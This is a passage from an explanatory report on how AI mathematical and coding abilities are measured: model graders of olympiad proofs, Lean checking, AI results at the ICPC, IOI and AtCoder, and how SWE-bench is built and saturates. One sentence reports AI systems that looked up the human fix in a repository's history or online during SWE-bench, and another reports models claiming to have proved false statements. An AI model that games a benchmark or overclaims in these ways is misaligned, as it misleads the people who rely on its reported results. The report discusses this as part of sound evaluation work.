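| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Three of the four models marked a typical solution between one and just over two points too high. The researchers' own new method makes a model write a case for each of the eight possible marks. The same model then repeatedly rates how fair these cases are, concentrating on the marks still in contention. This greatly reduced the three models' overmarking, but none of the four reached the experts' level of agreement, and the method can't be used on a problem that has no reference solution.

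Generous grading is especially risky for claims about gold medals, since an extra point or two on several proofs can lift a system over the cutoff. The study is small, with 48 solutions to six problems. None of the four graders in the table was among the strongest models by October 2026, and planted errors may be harder to find than those AI systems make on their own. The study's results are a reason to distrust partial credit from a model grader unless people have checked it, but they don't show that the best current models can't mark proofs.

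### MathArena's ways of marking

MathArena, a project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on recent mathematics problems and has tried most of these ways of marking. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena arranged for official juries to mark AI proofs at two contests for university students in 2025. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer contest in Hungary marked one set of AI solutions without knowing that a machine had written them, while the jury of the Putnam competition in North America knew that the six sets it marked were by AI. Blind marking seems the better design, because graders might be harsher or more lenient if they know a machine wrote the proof.

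For the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, two members of the MathArena team wrote the marking schemes. Each marked five of the ten problems and reviewed the other's decisions on the rest. Marking this way takes a lot of expert time for a single contest. For the 2026 USAMO, the team had several language models mark the proofs first, and then people reviewed all the solutions.

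NVIDIA's jury uses an adapted version of MathArena's procedure for combining models' marks. Three models mark a proof independently. If their marks are within two points of one another, the lowest counts. Otherwise, each model marks the proof again after seeing the others' assessments, and the lowest new mark counts. Taking the lowest mark counteracts generous grading, but the jury's marks were still about two points too high at the IMO. MathArena's own procedure gives the graders tools and marking criteria based on official solutions, which may make it more accurate.

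Dekoninck and colleagues still thought human review was necessary because model graders have biases, such as favoring their own output, that can make comparisons between systems unreliable. If one company's model marks proofs from several companies' systems, the ranking may partly reflect which company supplied the grader. The team also says that proof contests are too small to compare models reliably and can only track the progress of the field as a whole.

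MathArena has since retired all its contest benchmarks because of saturation and contamination concerns, which makes Das's perfect scores on the 2026 IMO easier to believe. MathArena's current tests use results from recent research papers, and it designed them so that nobody has to judge a long proof written in ordinary language.

One of these tests, ArXivMath, asks for a final answer, such as a number or formula. A model grader checks only whether the answer is equivalent to the one in the paper. In a check on earlier editions, the grader was right on 99.65% of responses. Comparing answers is evidently far easier for a language model than deciding how many points a flawed proof deserves. But because the grader doesn't check the reasoning, a model can get credit for a correct answer it reached by guessing or by a faulty argument.

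Another test, BrokenArXiv, gives models statements to prove that are known to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to determine what the model claims to have done. On a sample of 100 responses, the grader agreed with a human marker 95% of the time, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

When MathArena introduced BrokenArXiv in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. On the August edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never did so in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and reported that it couldn't prove it in the other 91. None of the freely downloadable models scored above 66.7% on this test, which is what a program would score by always declining to answer. At an olympiad too, a system that reports its own failures would leave fewer bad proofs for people to find.

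### What Lean can check

Lean removes the need for a grader to decide whether an argument is valid. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules, which prevents lenient marking. But it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, not that this statement means the same as the problem on the exam paper.

A formal statement in Lean can differ in meaning from the original problem. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that some quantity *a* − *b* is never negative. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone writes the problem with *a* and *b* as natural numbers, the formal statement is true whatever their values. Lean would accept a one-line proof, which would be valid but wouldn't solve the original problem. A dropped condition, a changed number or an assumption that already contains the conclusion can cause a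 similar mismatch.

Many IMO problems also ask contestants to find an answer, such as all the numbers with some property, and then prove it correct. The formal statement must contain that answer, so somebody has to find it before Lean can check a proof. In 2024 people translated the problems for Google, so the result's reliability depended on their translation as well as on Lean.

Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to automate all of this in *MAGENTA*. In their system, one language model solves the problem in ordinary language and commits to an answer. Another writes the problem and answer as a Lean statement, which a judge model compares with the original problem. If the judge accepts the statement, another model writes the Lean proof. When Lean rejects a proof, the judge decides whether the mathematics or only the code was wrong, and the system returns to the appropriate step. A separate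 check prevents the system from changing the approved statement or using a Lean command that lets an unfinished proof through.

The researchers call the result a "soft certificate" because a language model decides whether the formal statement is faithful. They report that their system solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, though not as an official entry. The model that did the reasoning in ordinary language has only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 550 billion in NVIDIA's. The result doesn't show how much of the success is due to the small model rather than the system around it.

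MAGENTA's judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the four models in the table above, it agreed most closely with the experts, but it still fell short of them. Comparing a formal statement with a problem is different from marking a proof and probably easier, but a mistake in the comparison would produce a false certificate that Lean couldn't detect. A person who knows Lean can guard against this by reading the six formal statements, which is far less work than marking six proofs.

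Lean also makes the task harder for the AI system, which has to spell out steps that a human marker would accept without comment and earns nothing for an incomplete proof. In MathArena's ArXivLean test, models have to prove formal statements in Lean. One of MathArena's researchers has compared these statements with the source papers. On the September 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8% of the statements and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2%. On that month's final-answer questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1%. The two tests use different problems, so the gap in scores doesn't measure the difficulty of Lean alone. The models' ranking also reversed between the tests, which suggests that the choice between final answers and formal proofs can affect which model looks better at mathematics.

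## How have AI systems done at programming contests, and were the conditions equal?

Programming contests avoid most of the arguments over marking that follow the IMO, because a computer runs each submitted program on hidden tests. Hardly anyone disputes that the AI systems' programs worked, but people disagree about whether a system running on hundreds of chips competed on equal terms with three students sharing a computer.

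OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the 2024 IOI and ranked in the 49th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Two years later, an NVIDIA system outscored every IOI contestant.

| Contest | Developer | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI | Second place | First place |
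| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Behind five of 330 contestants | First place |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 of 600 points |

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

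The ICPC finals brought 139 university teams to Baku, Azerbaijan, in September 2025. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Google followed the contest's rules under its organisers' supervision but didn't compete alongside the teams. According to The Decoder, an official ICPC judge evaluated OpenAI's programs in parallel with the students' entries.

OpenAI used GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model to write solutions, and the experimental model selected which to submit, according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad that Willison (2025) reproduces. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, each on the first submission. The experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth submission.

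*How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* (Crouse, 2025), which draws on an interview with OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky, reports that the experimental model succeeded on its second attempt. Both accounts could be true if GPT-5 wrote most of the rejected programs, though neither includes that detail.

Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. It started ten minutes after the students. Several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then improved their solutions using all the copies' attempts.

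One of the ten was Problem C, which no university team solved. It asked how to set a network of ducts so that liquid would fill every reservoir as quickly as possible. A duct could be partly open, so there were infinitely many settings. Gemini's solution gave each reservoir a priority value. Once the priorities are fixed, a program can find the best setting by dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and combines the answers. The minimax theorem connects this easier task to the original one. In symbols, it is roughly

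max over *x* of min over *i* of fᵢ(x) = min over *w* of max over *x* of Σ wᵢfᵢ(x)

Here *x* is a setting of the ducts, fᵢ(x) is the flow into reservoir *i*, and the priorities wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The left side is the original problem of maximising the flow into the worst-served reservoir. On the right side, the quantity to minimise forms a bowl when plotted against the priorities. Gemini's program looked for the bottom by ternary search, which compares two points inside an interval, discards the outer third next to the higher one, and repeats.

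The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but its review didn't cover the system, the process or the model. The IMO's president had set the same limit on the IMO's review two months earlier. The judge's verdict is good evidence that the programs were correct, but readers have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how they produced them.

### AtCoder's two kinds of contest

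AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, holds two kinds of finals. In its algorithm contest, as at the ICPC, a program's answers are either right or wrong. In its heuristic contest, nobody is expected to find the best possible answer. A task might ask for a short delivery route through 1,000 addresses. Any valid route would earn points, and shorter routes would earn more. Contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out.

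OpenAI's model came second in the 2025 heuristic final, behind a competitor known as Psyho. It worked for ten hours without human help and lost its early lead about midway.

In July 2026 an OpenAI system played an exhibition match against the finalists of the algorithm contest, at an event OpenAI sponsored. It solved three of the five problems quickly, a fourth after about three hours, and the fifth later in the contest. No human solved more than three problems.

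Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold to increase test-time compute, and that it had no internet access. He also said that OpenAI's systems couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier. Psyho noted that the system used to either find a solution quickly or fail completely, but no longer did.

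Although it was only one contest with five problems, this match is better evidence than the ICPC that AI can beat every human at such contests. The ICPC finalists are students, while AtCoder invites many of the best competitive programmers in the world.

### NVIDIA's run at the 2026 IOI

The 2026 IOI drew nearly 400 contestants to Tashkent in August. Xu Qiwen of China had the top score among them, 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The gold cutoff was 361.12, and NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 on the same problems.

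Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran their system during the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), before the problems were public. They kept to the official time limits, used the same submission platform as the contestants, and gave the system no internet access. But the system wasn't an official entrant, and the IOI didn't supervise the run.

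The system used a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the language model behind NVIDIA's IMO entry, with extra training on contest problems. The researchers built a loop around the model that generates programs, submits some, and uses the scores to write better ones.

In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote up to 200 programs for a problem, of which the system could submit only ten. If 180 of them used the same idea, ten picked at random would include about nine versions of it. The system therefore picked programs that differed from one another. Starting from a set *C* of chosen programs, it repeatedly added the program *c* with the largest value of

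min over *z* in *C* of [1 − sim(c, z)]

where sim(c, z) measures how similar two programs are. This is the program whose closest match in the chosen set is least like it. The system then grouped every other program with the chosen one it most resembled, and submitted the most promising program from each group.

The judge returned a score for each subtask, and the system kept a running record of the best score on each:

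Aᵣ(t) = max(Aᵣ₋₁(t), best score on subtask *t* in round *r*)

The next round's prompt contained this record and three earlier programs. The system chose those programs to preserve solved subtasks, address the unsolved ones and keep the ideas varied. Because the IOI counts the best result on each subtask, the system didn't have to find one program that solved them all.

In the fifth and last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs. It also wrote 50 test-data generators, from which the system obtained 100 valid inputs. The system ran all the programs on these inputs, ranked the programs with a scoring script the model had also written, and submitted the top ten. That brought the total to as many as 1,800 programs and 50 submissions per problem.

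To write so many programs in time, NVIDIA stored its model's numbers less precisely. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score on the 2025 IOI, when it wrote one program per problem, from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points. NVIDIA evidently expected the extra attempts to more than make up for the lower quality of each one.

After the contest, the researchers ran a standard version of the loop five times on the 2026 problems. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The lowest was just under Xu's score, so the system was likely but not certain to beat the best human. The live run's score is within this range, so one run can't show that the special fifth round helped.

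No other laboratory seems to have published an IOI 2026 score, although The Decoder had expected the contest to be OpenAI's next target. Ficek and colleagues, writing after the contest, believed their system was the first to outscore the top human on any IOI problem set.

### What the specialised training added

Before the contest, the researchers measured each part of their method on the 2025 IOI problems, which they had kept out of the training data. They used a small model with 30 billion parameters and the large one with 550 billion. The gold cutoff that year was 438.3 points.

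| Stage | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before contest training, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After training on worked solutions | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | Not tried |
| With five rounds of the loop | 468 | 502 |

Training on worked solutions more than doubled the small model's score but raised the large model's by only about 11%, because the large model started out much stronger and trained on fewer examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that earned full marks, added 11 points to the small model's score. The researchers suspect this was partly because the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail.

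The worked solutions came from another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3%, or about 332 points, with one program per problem. Both of NVIDIA's trained models scored lower under the same limit, so the training seems to have passed on skills that an existing model already had. For the 2026 contest, NVIDIA switched to a stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, and the large model's score rose to about 356.

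Even when the best result on each subtask from 200 independent programs counted, the untrained small model scored 272 points, less than the trained model scored with a single program. Under the same scoring, the trained model reached 461. With the loop, it scored 468 using only 50 submissions, so much of the loop's value came from using a limited number of submissions well.

### Comparing the conditions

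| Condition | Human contestants | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five hours at the ICPC; two five-hour sessions at the IOI | The same |
| Hardware | One computer per ICPC team or IOI contestant | Up to 760 GPUs for NVIDIA; apparently undisclosed for OpenAI and Google |
| Parallel attempts | Limited by the number of people and computers | Several per problem for OpenAI and Google; 200 to 1,000 per round for NVIDIA |
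| Running code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Internet | None | None for OpenAI and NVIDIA; Google says only that it followed ICPC rules |
| Submissions | Time penalty for rejected attempts at the ICPC; at most 50 per problem at the IOI | The same rules |
| Reference material | Programming-language manuals and a few pages of notes at the ICPC | Whatever the model learned in training |

Press reports sometimes make the conditions sound more equal than they were. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*, writes that the models worked under the same hardware limits as the student teams. The submitted programs may have run under those limits, but the models themselves could hardly have done so. A commenter in a discussion opened by jonathanirvings on the contest site Codeforces quotes the ICPC's announcement as saying that OpenAI was "not limited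 by the more restrictive Championship environment". Google's set-up seems to have been closer to the students'.

Few of these differences matter for the claim that a system *solved the problem*. A program that passes the hidden tests is just as correct if the system used 760 chips to find it. The claim does require that the problem be new, that no person help, and that the system not use its submissions to work out the hidden test data. One Codeforces commenter worried about this last possibility because the ICPC doesn't limit submissions. Another replied that the ICPC reveals only the type of failure, such as a wrong answer or running too long, and not which test the program failed. Eight such rejections provide far too little information to reconstruct the tests.

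The IOI's subtask scores give more feedback than the ICPC judge, which only accepts or rejects a solution, and NVIDIA's loop benefited from that extra feedback. When the researchers replayed the 2025 ICPC problems, the large model solved an average of 9.0 problems after the first round and 9.6 after the second, then stopped improving. Students at the IOI see subtask scores too, so the loop had no unfair advantage there, but it may do less well in a contest with less informative feedback.

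Hardware and parallel attempts matter a great deal to the claim that a system *beat every human*. The IOI's limit of 50 submissions per problem applied equally to NVIDIA's system and the students, but a student would have to submit a program every two minutes to use all 150 submissions for the three problems in a five-hour session. The limit constrained NVIDIA's system but had little effect on the students. With only one program per problem, the best version of NVIDIA's model would have scored about 356 points at the 2025 IOI, 82 below the gold cutoff. This comparison isn't fair either, because students also get more than one try, but it shows how much the system depended on repeated attempts.

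ICPC teams have to choose which problems to spend their time on. On the scoreboard from ICPC (2025), none of the teams in 7th to 13th place submitted a program for Problem C. Some of them might have solved it with more time and two more computers. A system that can run many copies of a model doesn't have to choose between problems.

The penalties made little difference in 2025. OpenAI's eight rejections added 160 minutes to its time, but time only breaks ties and no one else solved all 12 problems. Google made 17 submissions for the ten problems it solved, a similar number to the student teams from the University of Zagreb, which made 15, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which made 20. Both student teams solved nine problems. The fourth-placed team, the last to win gold, also solved nine, so penalties could have changed Google's rank among the medallists but not its gold-medal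 result.

It is harder to judge whether students and models had equal access to reference material. The machine setup published by ICPC (2026) includes manuals for Java and C++, while a language model has learned from a vast amount of code and many old contest problems. Students have also spent years studying old problems, though, and can use what they learned. The models' exposure to more material may help explain why they do well, but it isn't a reason to dismiss their results.

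Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that their system and the students faced the same contest limits but had unequal resources. The same seems true of the ICPC results. The systems outscored people in the time available, which is what matters to someone who needs an answer in five hours and can pay for the computing power. The results don't show that the systems were more efficient or would win on a student's budget.

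### Live runs and replays

In a live contest, a model can't have trained on the solutions because they haven't been published yet. Google also says that a similar version of Gemini could reach gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 ICPC finals, but it bases that claim on internal tests using problems that had been public for a year or more. Those results are weaker evidence because the model may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

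Even when a contest problem is very recent, a model's result on it can be hard to compare with the contestants' results. NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a November 2026 test of three models on a problem from a Codeforces contest held five days earlier. Of the 519 human contestants, only the winner had solved it, nearly 110 minutes into the two-hour contest. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after about 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after about 15 and a half. Claude Opus 5.5, whose tools the testers had switched off, returned a command for checking its guess by brute force but no solution.

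The models had only this problem to solve, while the contestants had seven. The testers also judged the programs on their own computer instead of submitting them to Codeforces. Both programs gave correct answers on 10,000 small cases. Six large cases had no known answer, so the testers could only check that the two programs agreed. Since both relied on the same rule about each player's largest pieces, they could have shared a mistake. The programs were probably correct, but an official judge would have confirmed whether they were.

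The ICPC scheduled its 2026 World Finals for 15–20 November in Dubai. No AI developer seems to have announced a result from them by early December, and it is unclear whether any took part. The 2025 finals are still the latest ICPC contest with known official AI results.

### What contest problems leave out

Lin and Cheng write that the ICPC requires the same skills as many fields of science and engineering: understanding a complex problem, planning a solution in several steps, and carrying it out without mistakes. There is surely some overlap, but parts of a programmer's job are much easier in a contest. Ficek and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

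A contest problem specifies exactly the program's input, required output and time limit. A customer who reports that "the export is broken" specifies none of these, so a programmer may have to find out which export the customer means, what it should have produced, and whether the old behaviour was a fault at all. Often the customer hasn't decided, so the answer can't be found without talking to them, however much computing power is used.

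Contestants also start with an empty file. Psyho described the problems in AtCoder's algorithm contest as requiring a lot of thought but relatively easy to implement. At work, even a simple idea may be difficult to implement, because the change has to fit into hundreds of thousands of lines of code that other people wrote. For example, a programmer correcting how a shop's software rounds prices may need to find every invoice, refund and tax report that depends on the old rounding.

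Nobody has to maintain a program after a contest. The judge will accept it even if its variable names are meaningless and it fails on inputs that the problem statement rules out. In a company, colleagues may need to read and change a program years later, after its author has left and the requirements have changed.

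## How does SWE-bench turn a software bug into a test, and how fast did scores rise?

SWE-bench takes its tasks from software that people have to maintain. The best reported score rose from about 2% in 2023 to more than 95% in 2026, although the set of tasks and the software around the models also changed.

### From a repair to a task

In an open-source project, a developer who has fixed an issue submits the fix as a *pull request*, which the project's *maintainers* either merge into the code or send back. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code from before and after each fix, and kept a pull request as a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left about one in 40 of those collected.

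Each surviving pull request contains a human-written fix, called the *gold patch*, which serves as the reference answer, and tests that can check other answers. These are called *hidden tests* because the AI system doesn't see them. The testers give the system the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code as it was just before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines in 3,000 files.

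SWE-bench then grades the system's patch with two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests failed on the old code and must now pass, as evidence that the bug is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests passed on the old code and must still pass, as evidence that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The median task has 51 tests of existing behaviour, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. A single test therefore often determines whether a patch counts as fixing the bug.

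Restoring the old code takes care because a project's folder usually contains its whole history, including later fixes. CAIS collected cases in which AI systems found the human fix in that history or looked for the repaired code online. It now hides the history and blocks GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. Epoch AI takes similar precautions when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

### A two-line fix

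One task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A Django site can offer several ways to log in, such as a password or an emailed link, and each has its own piece of code called a backend. The task began with a ticket by Augustin (2019), *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*. The ticket's log links it to pull request 11451, which gives the task its number.

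Augustin had noticed that Django's standard password backend did useless work when someone logged in another way. It received no username but still searched the database for a user without one, even though every user must have a username. When it found nobody, it ran the password hasher, which is deliberately slow. Django runs the hasher for unknown usernames so that an attacker can't work out which accounts exist by timing the replies.

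The gold patch adds two lines:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

If either the username or the password is missing, the function now stops before it reaches the database.

The fix goes directly after the function's existing first lines. On sites that identify users by another field, such as an email address, those lines copy that field into the username. If a patch put the new lines first, the username would still be empty on those sites, and the function would reject users with valid passwords. A pass-to-pass test that logs in with such a field should catch this error, even though the patch fixes the reported bug.

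Augustin found the problem while writing tests that count database queries. A fail-to-pass test can also count queries, by calling the function without a username and failing if the function makes any. The old code would fail this test and the repaired code would pass.

Augustin also proposed the two lines in his report, and Django adopted them unchanged. He had concluded that skipping the slow calculation wouldn't help an attacker, since different backends take different times anyway. An AI system that reads the report is given both the fix and the reasoning, so it mainly has to find the function and put the lines in the right place.

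Some researchers call fixes suggested in bug reports "solution leaks". In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) disagree, because suggested fixes are common in real bug reports and many projects ask for them. That is a good reason to keep these tasks, but passing one is weaker evidence of skill than passing a task whose report describes only the symptom.

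### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

Automatic filtering let through unfair or impossible tasks, such as those whose tests required something the issue didn't mention. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the worst of the three ratings on each question and dropped every task with a 2 or 3 on either, along with tasks that had other serious problems.

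This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI included as many of the longest tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500. Letting any one reviewer reject a task also removes sound ones. If each reviewer wrongly rejected one sound task in ten, three reviewers would remove 27% of the sound tasks.

With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks, compared with 16% of the original set. Some of this gain came from an easier mix of tasks, since about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the Verified ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which suggests the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

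The next table combines OpenAI's counts with Brand and Denain's analysis.

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Tasks | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | Not given |

The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers do four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. However, the estimates assume someone who already knows the project, and it is unclear how well these engineers knew the code. Four tasks are also too few to correct the whole scale.

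The tasks are also concentrated in a few projects. Nearly half come from Django, and the five largest projects supply more than 80%. A system that fixed 95% of the Django tasks and 60% of those from each of the other 11 projects would score about 77%, but only 63% if every project counted equally. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a company whose code looks nothing like Django.

Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% add features and 4% reorganise code. Small repairs dominate partly because of how the tasks were selected. Pull requests that include tests are often self-contained bug fixes, and the reviewers removed requests that were too vague to test.

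### From 2% to 95%

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and some files chosen by keyword search, and asked it to write a patch without opening other files or running code. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. At one of the tested context lengths, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. But even with exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%, so the search was not its main problem. More than half of its patches were so badly formed that software couldn't apply them.

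Scaffolds that let models explore and edit the code raised scores considerably. An early one, SWE-agent, reached 12.5%, and the best systems reached 20% by August 2024. Later models needed less scaffolding. The maintainers of SWE-bench reported in July 2025 that a scaffold of only 100 lines had scored 65% on Verified.

| Date | Model or result | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | SWE-bench | 1.96% |
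| August 2024 | Best listed system | SWE-bench | 20% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| By June 2025 | Claude 3.7 with a custom scaffold | Verified | 70.2% |
| About August 2025 | Best reported | Verified | 74.9% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Pro (public tasks) | 23.3% |
| February 2026 | Best reported | Verified | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Pro (public tasks) | 80.3% |
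| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Pro (public tasks) | 81.2% |

The rows come from different testers and scaffolds, so small differences between them mean little. Developers also sometimes left out tasks that wouldn't run on their computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 Verified tasks. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be from about 71.5% to 76% on the full set, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23.

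OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) noted in February that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI blamed faulty tasks and models' training on the solutions, stopped reporting Verified scores and advised others to do the same. It had released the benchmark 18 months earlier, and Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) calls the reversal the most visible sign of a wider problem with coding leaderboards.

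The slowdown didn't last. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 88.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 95.5%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' documents. These seem to be the latest Verified scores from a leading developer. In September, Anthropic left the benchmark out of its results summary for Fable 5.1.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder than Verified and less exposed to contamination. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three sets:

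| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale keeps the tasks private for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 start-ups' private projects | Scale keeps the code private but publishes scores |

Deng and colleagues excluded fixes of up to ten lines from Pro. They found that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines, whereas the average gold patch in Pro changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. No project supplies more than about 100 of Pro's tasks, so none can dominate the score as Django does in Verified. Pro's public tasks use Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python.

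All the open-source projects have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. But a licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading the code, so the private sets offer firmer protection. When Pro appeared, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each scored about 23% on the public tasks. GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Claude 17.8% on the commercial ones. The start-ups' code may be harder to work on, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models had seen the public tasks.

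Pro also gives the AI system more information than SWE-bench does. People rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements, plus the names of any functions or classes that the tests use. This should keep a correct fix from failing because it uses different names. But Deng and colleagues point out that Pro therefore measures how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it resolves an ambiguous one. Pro's tasks are longer than Verified's, but their detailed instructions are less typical of ordinary work.

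OpenAI reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models account for only part of that rise. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch, but Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard now lists it at 41.8% with a high reasoning setting. Scale seems to have raised the limit from 50 steps to 250 and removed a cap on spending, so looser conditions could explain about 18 of the 57 points. The 80.3% score matches Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5, in a different set-up. A rise from 41.8% to 80.3% would still be very fast.

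### Why scores flatten

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a score of 81.2% on Pro, which seems to be the highest published. Less than three months earlier, Fable 5 had scored 80%. Such a small gain could mean that models have stopped improving at this kind of work, or that the benchmark has little room left to show further improvement.

A formula from educational testing helps to explain the second possibility. Stanford's AIMS lab applies it to the results of 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified. In this formula, called the Rasch model, the probability *p* that a system solves a task depends on the system's ability θ and the task's difficulty *z*:

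p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

If ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. Suppose all tasks have difficulty 0, and a system's ability rises from 0 to 4 in four equal steps. Its score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the first step adds 23 points and the last adds three. The model fits the Verified results well. For a random success and a random failure from the results the lab had held back, it gives the success the higher probability 94% of the time.

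The formula also suggests that progress on these tasks really was slower before February 2026 and then sped up, and that a ceiling at 100% didn't cause the earlier slowdown. If we treat all Verified tasks as equally hard, which is a crude simplification, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% corresponds to about 0.35 units of ability in six months, and the rise from 80.9% to 95.5% to about 1.6 units in roughly four months. Scores alone can't show how much of the later gain came from better repairs and how much from remembered fixes.

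A model that scores 95% leaves only about 25 of the 500 Verified tasks unsolved, and if some of those are faulty, even fewer can be used to compare stronger models. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ by half a point, or two or three tasks. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so it makes little sense to rank one above the other as a programmer. Scores near zero are also hard to compare. In 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2 were within a point of each other on the original SWE-bench because both failed almost every task.

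The Stanford lab nevertheless marks Verified as not saturated. That is reasonable if many of its 134 systems score well below the top, because a benchmark that is saturated for the best models can still distinguish between small or cheap ones. Some gaps on Pro were also still large in September. Anthropic's three strongest models were within two points of one another, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 17 points below Fable 5.1.

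Other tests show whether ability kept rising while SWE-bench Pro scores flattened. Anthropic ran most of the comparisons in the next table, and FrontierSWE's developers ran the ones on their benchmark.

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | 81.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs in nine languages) | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (changes fit to merge) | 53.5% | 50.9% |
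| FrontierSWE v2 (projects lasting many hours) | 0.48 out of 1 | 0.57 out of 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical work on a command line) | 42% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research tasks) | 24.7% | 52.6% |

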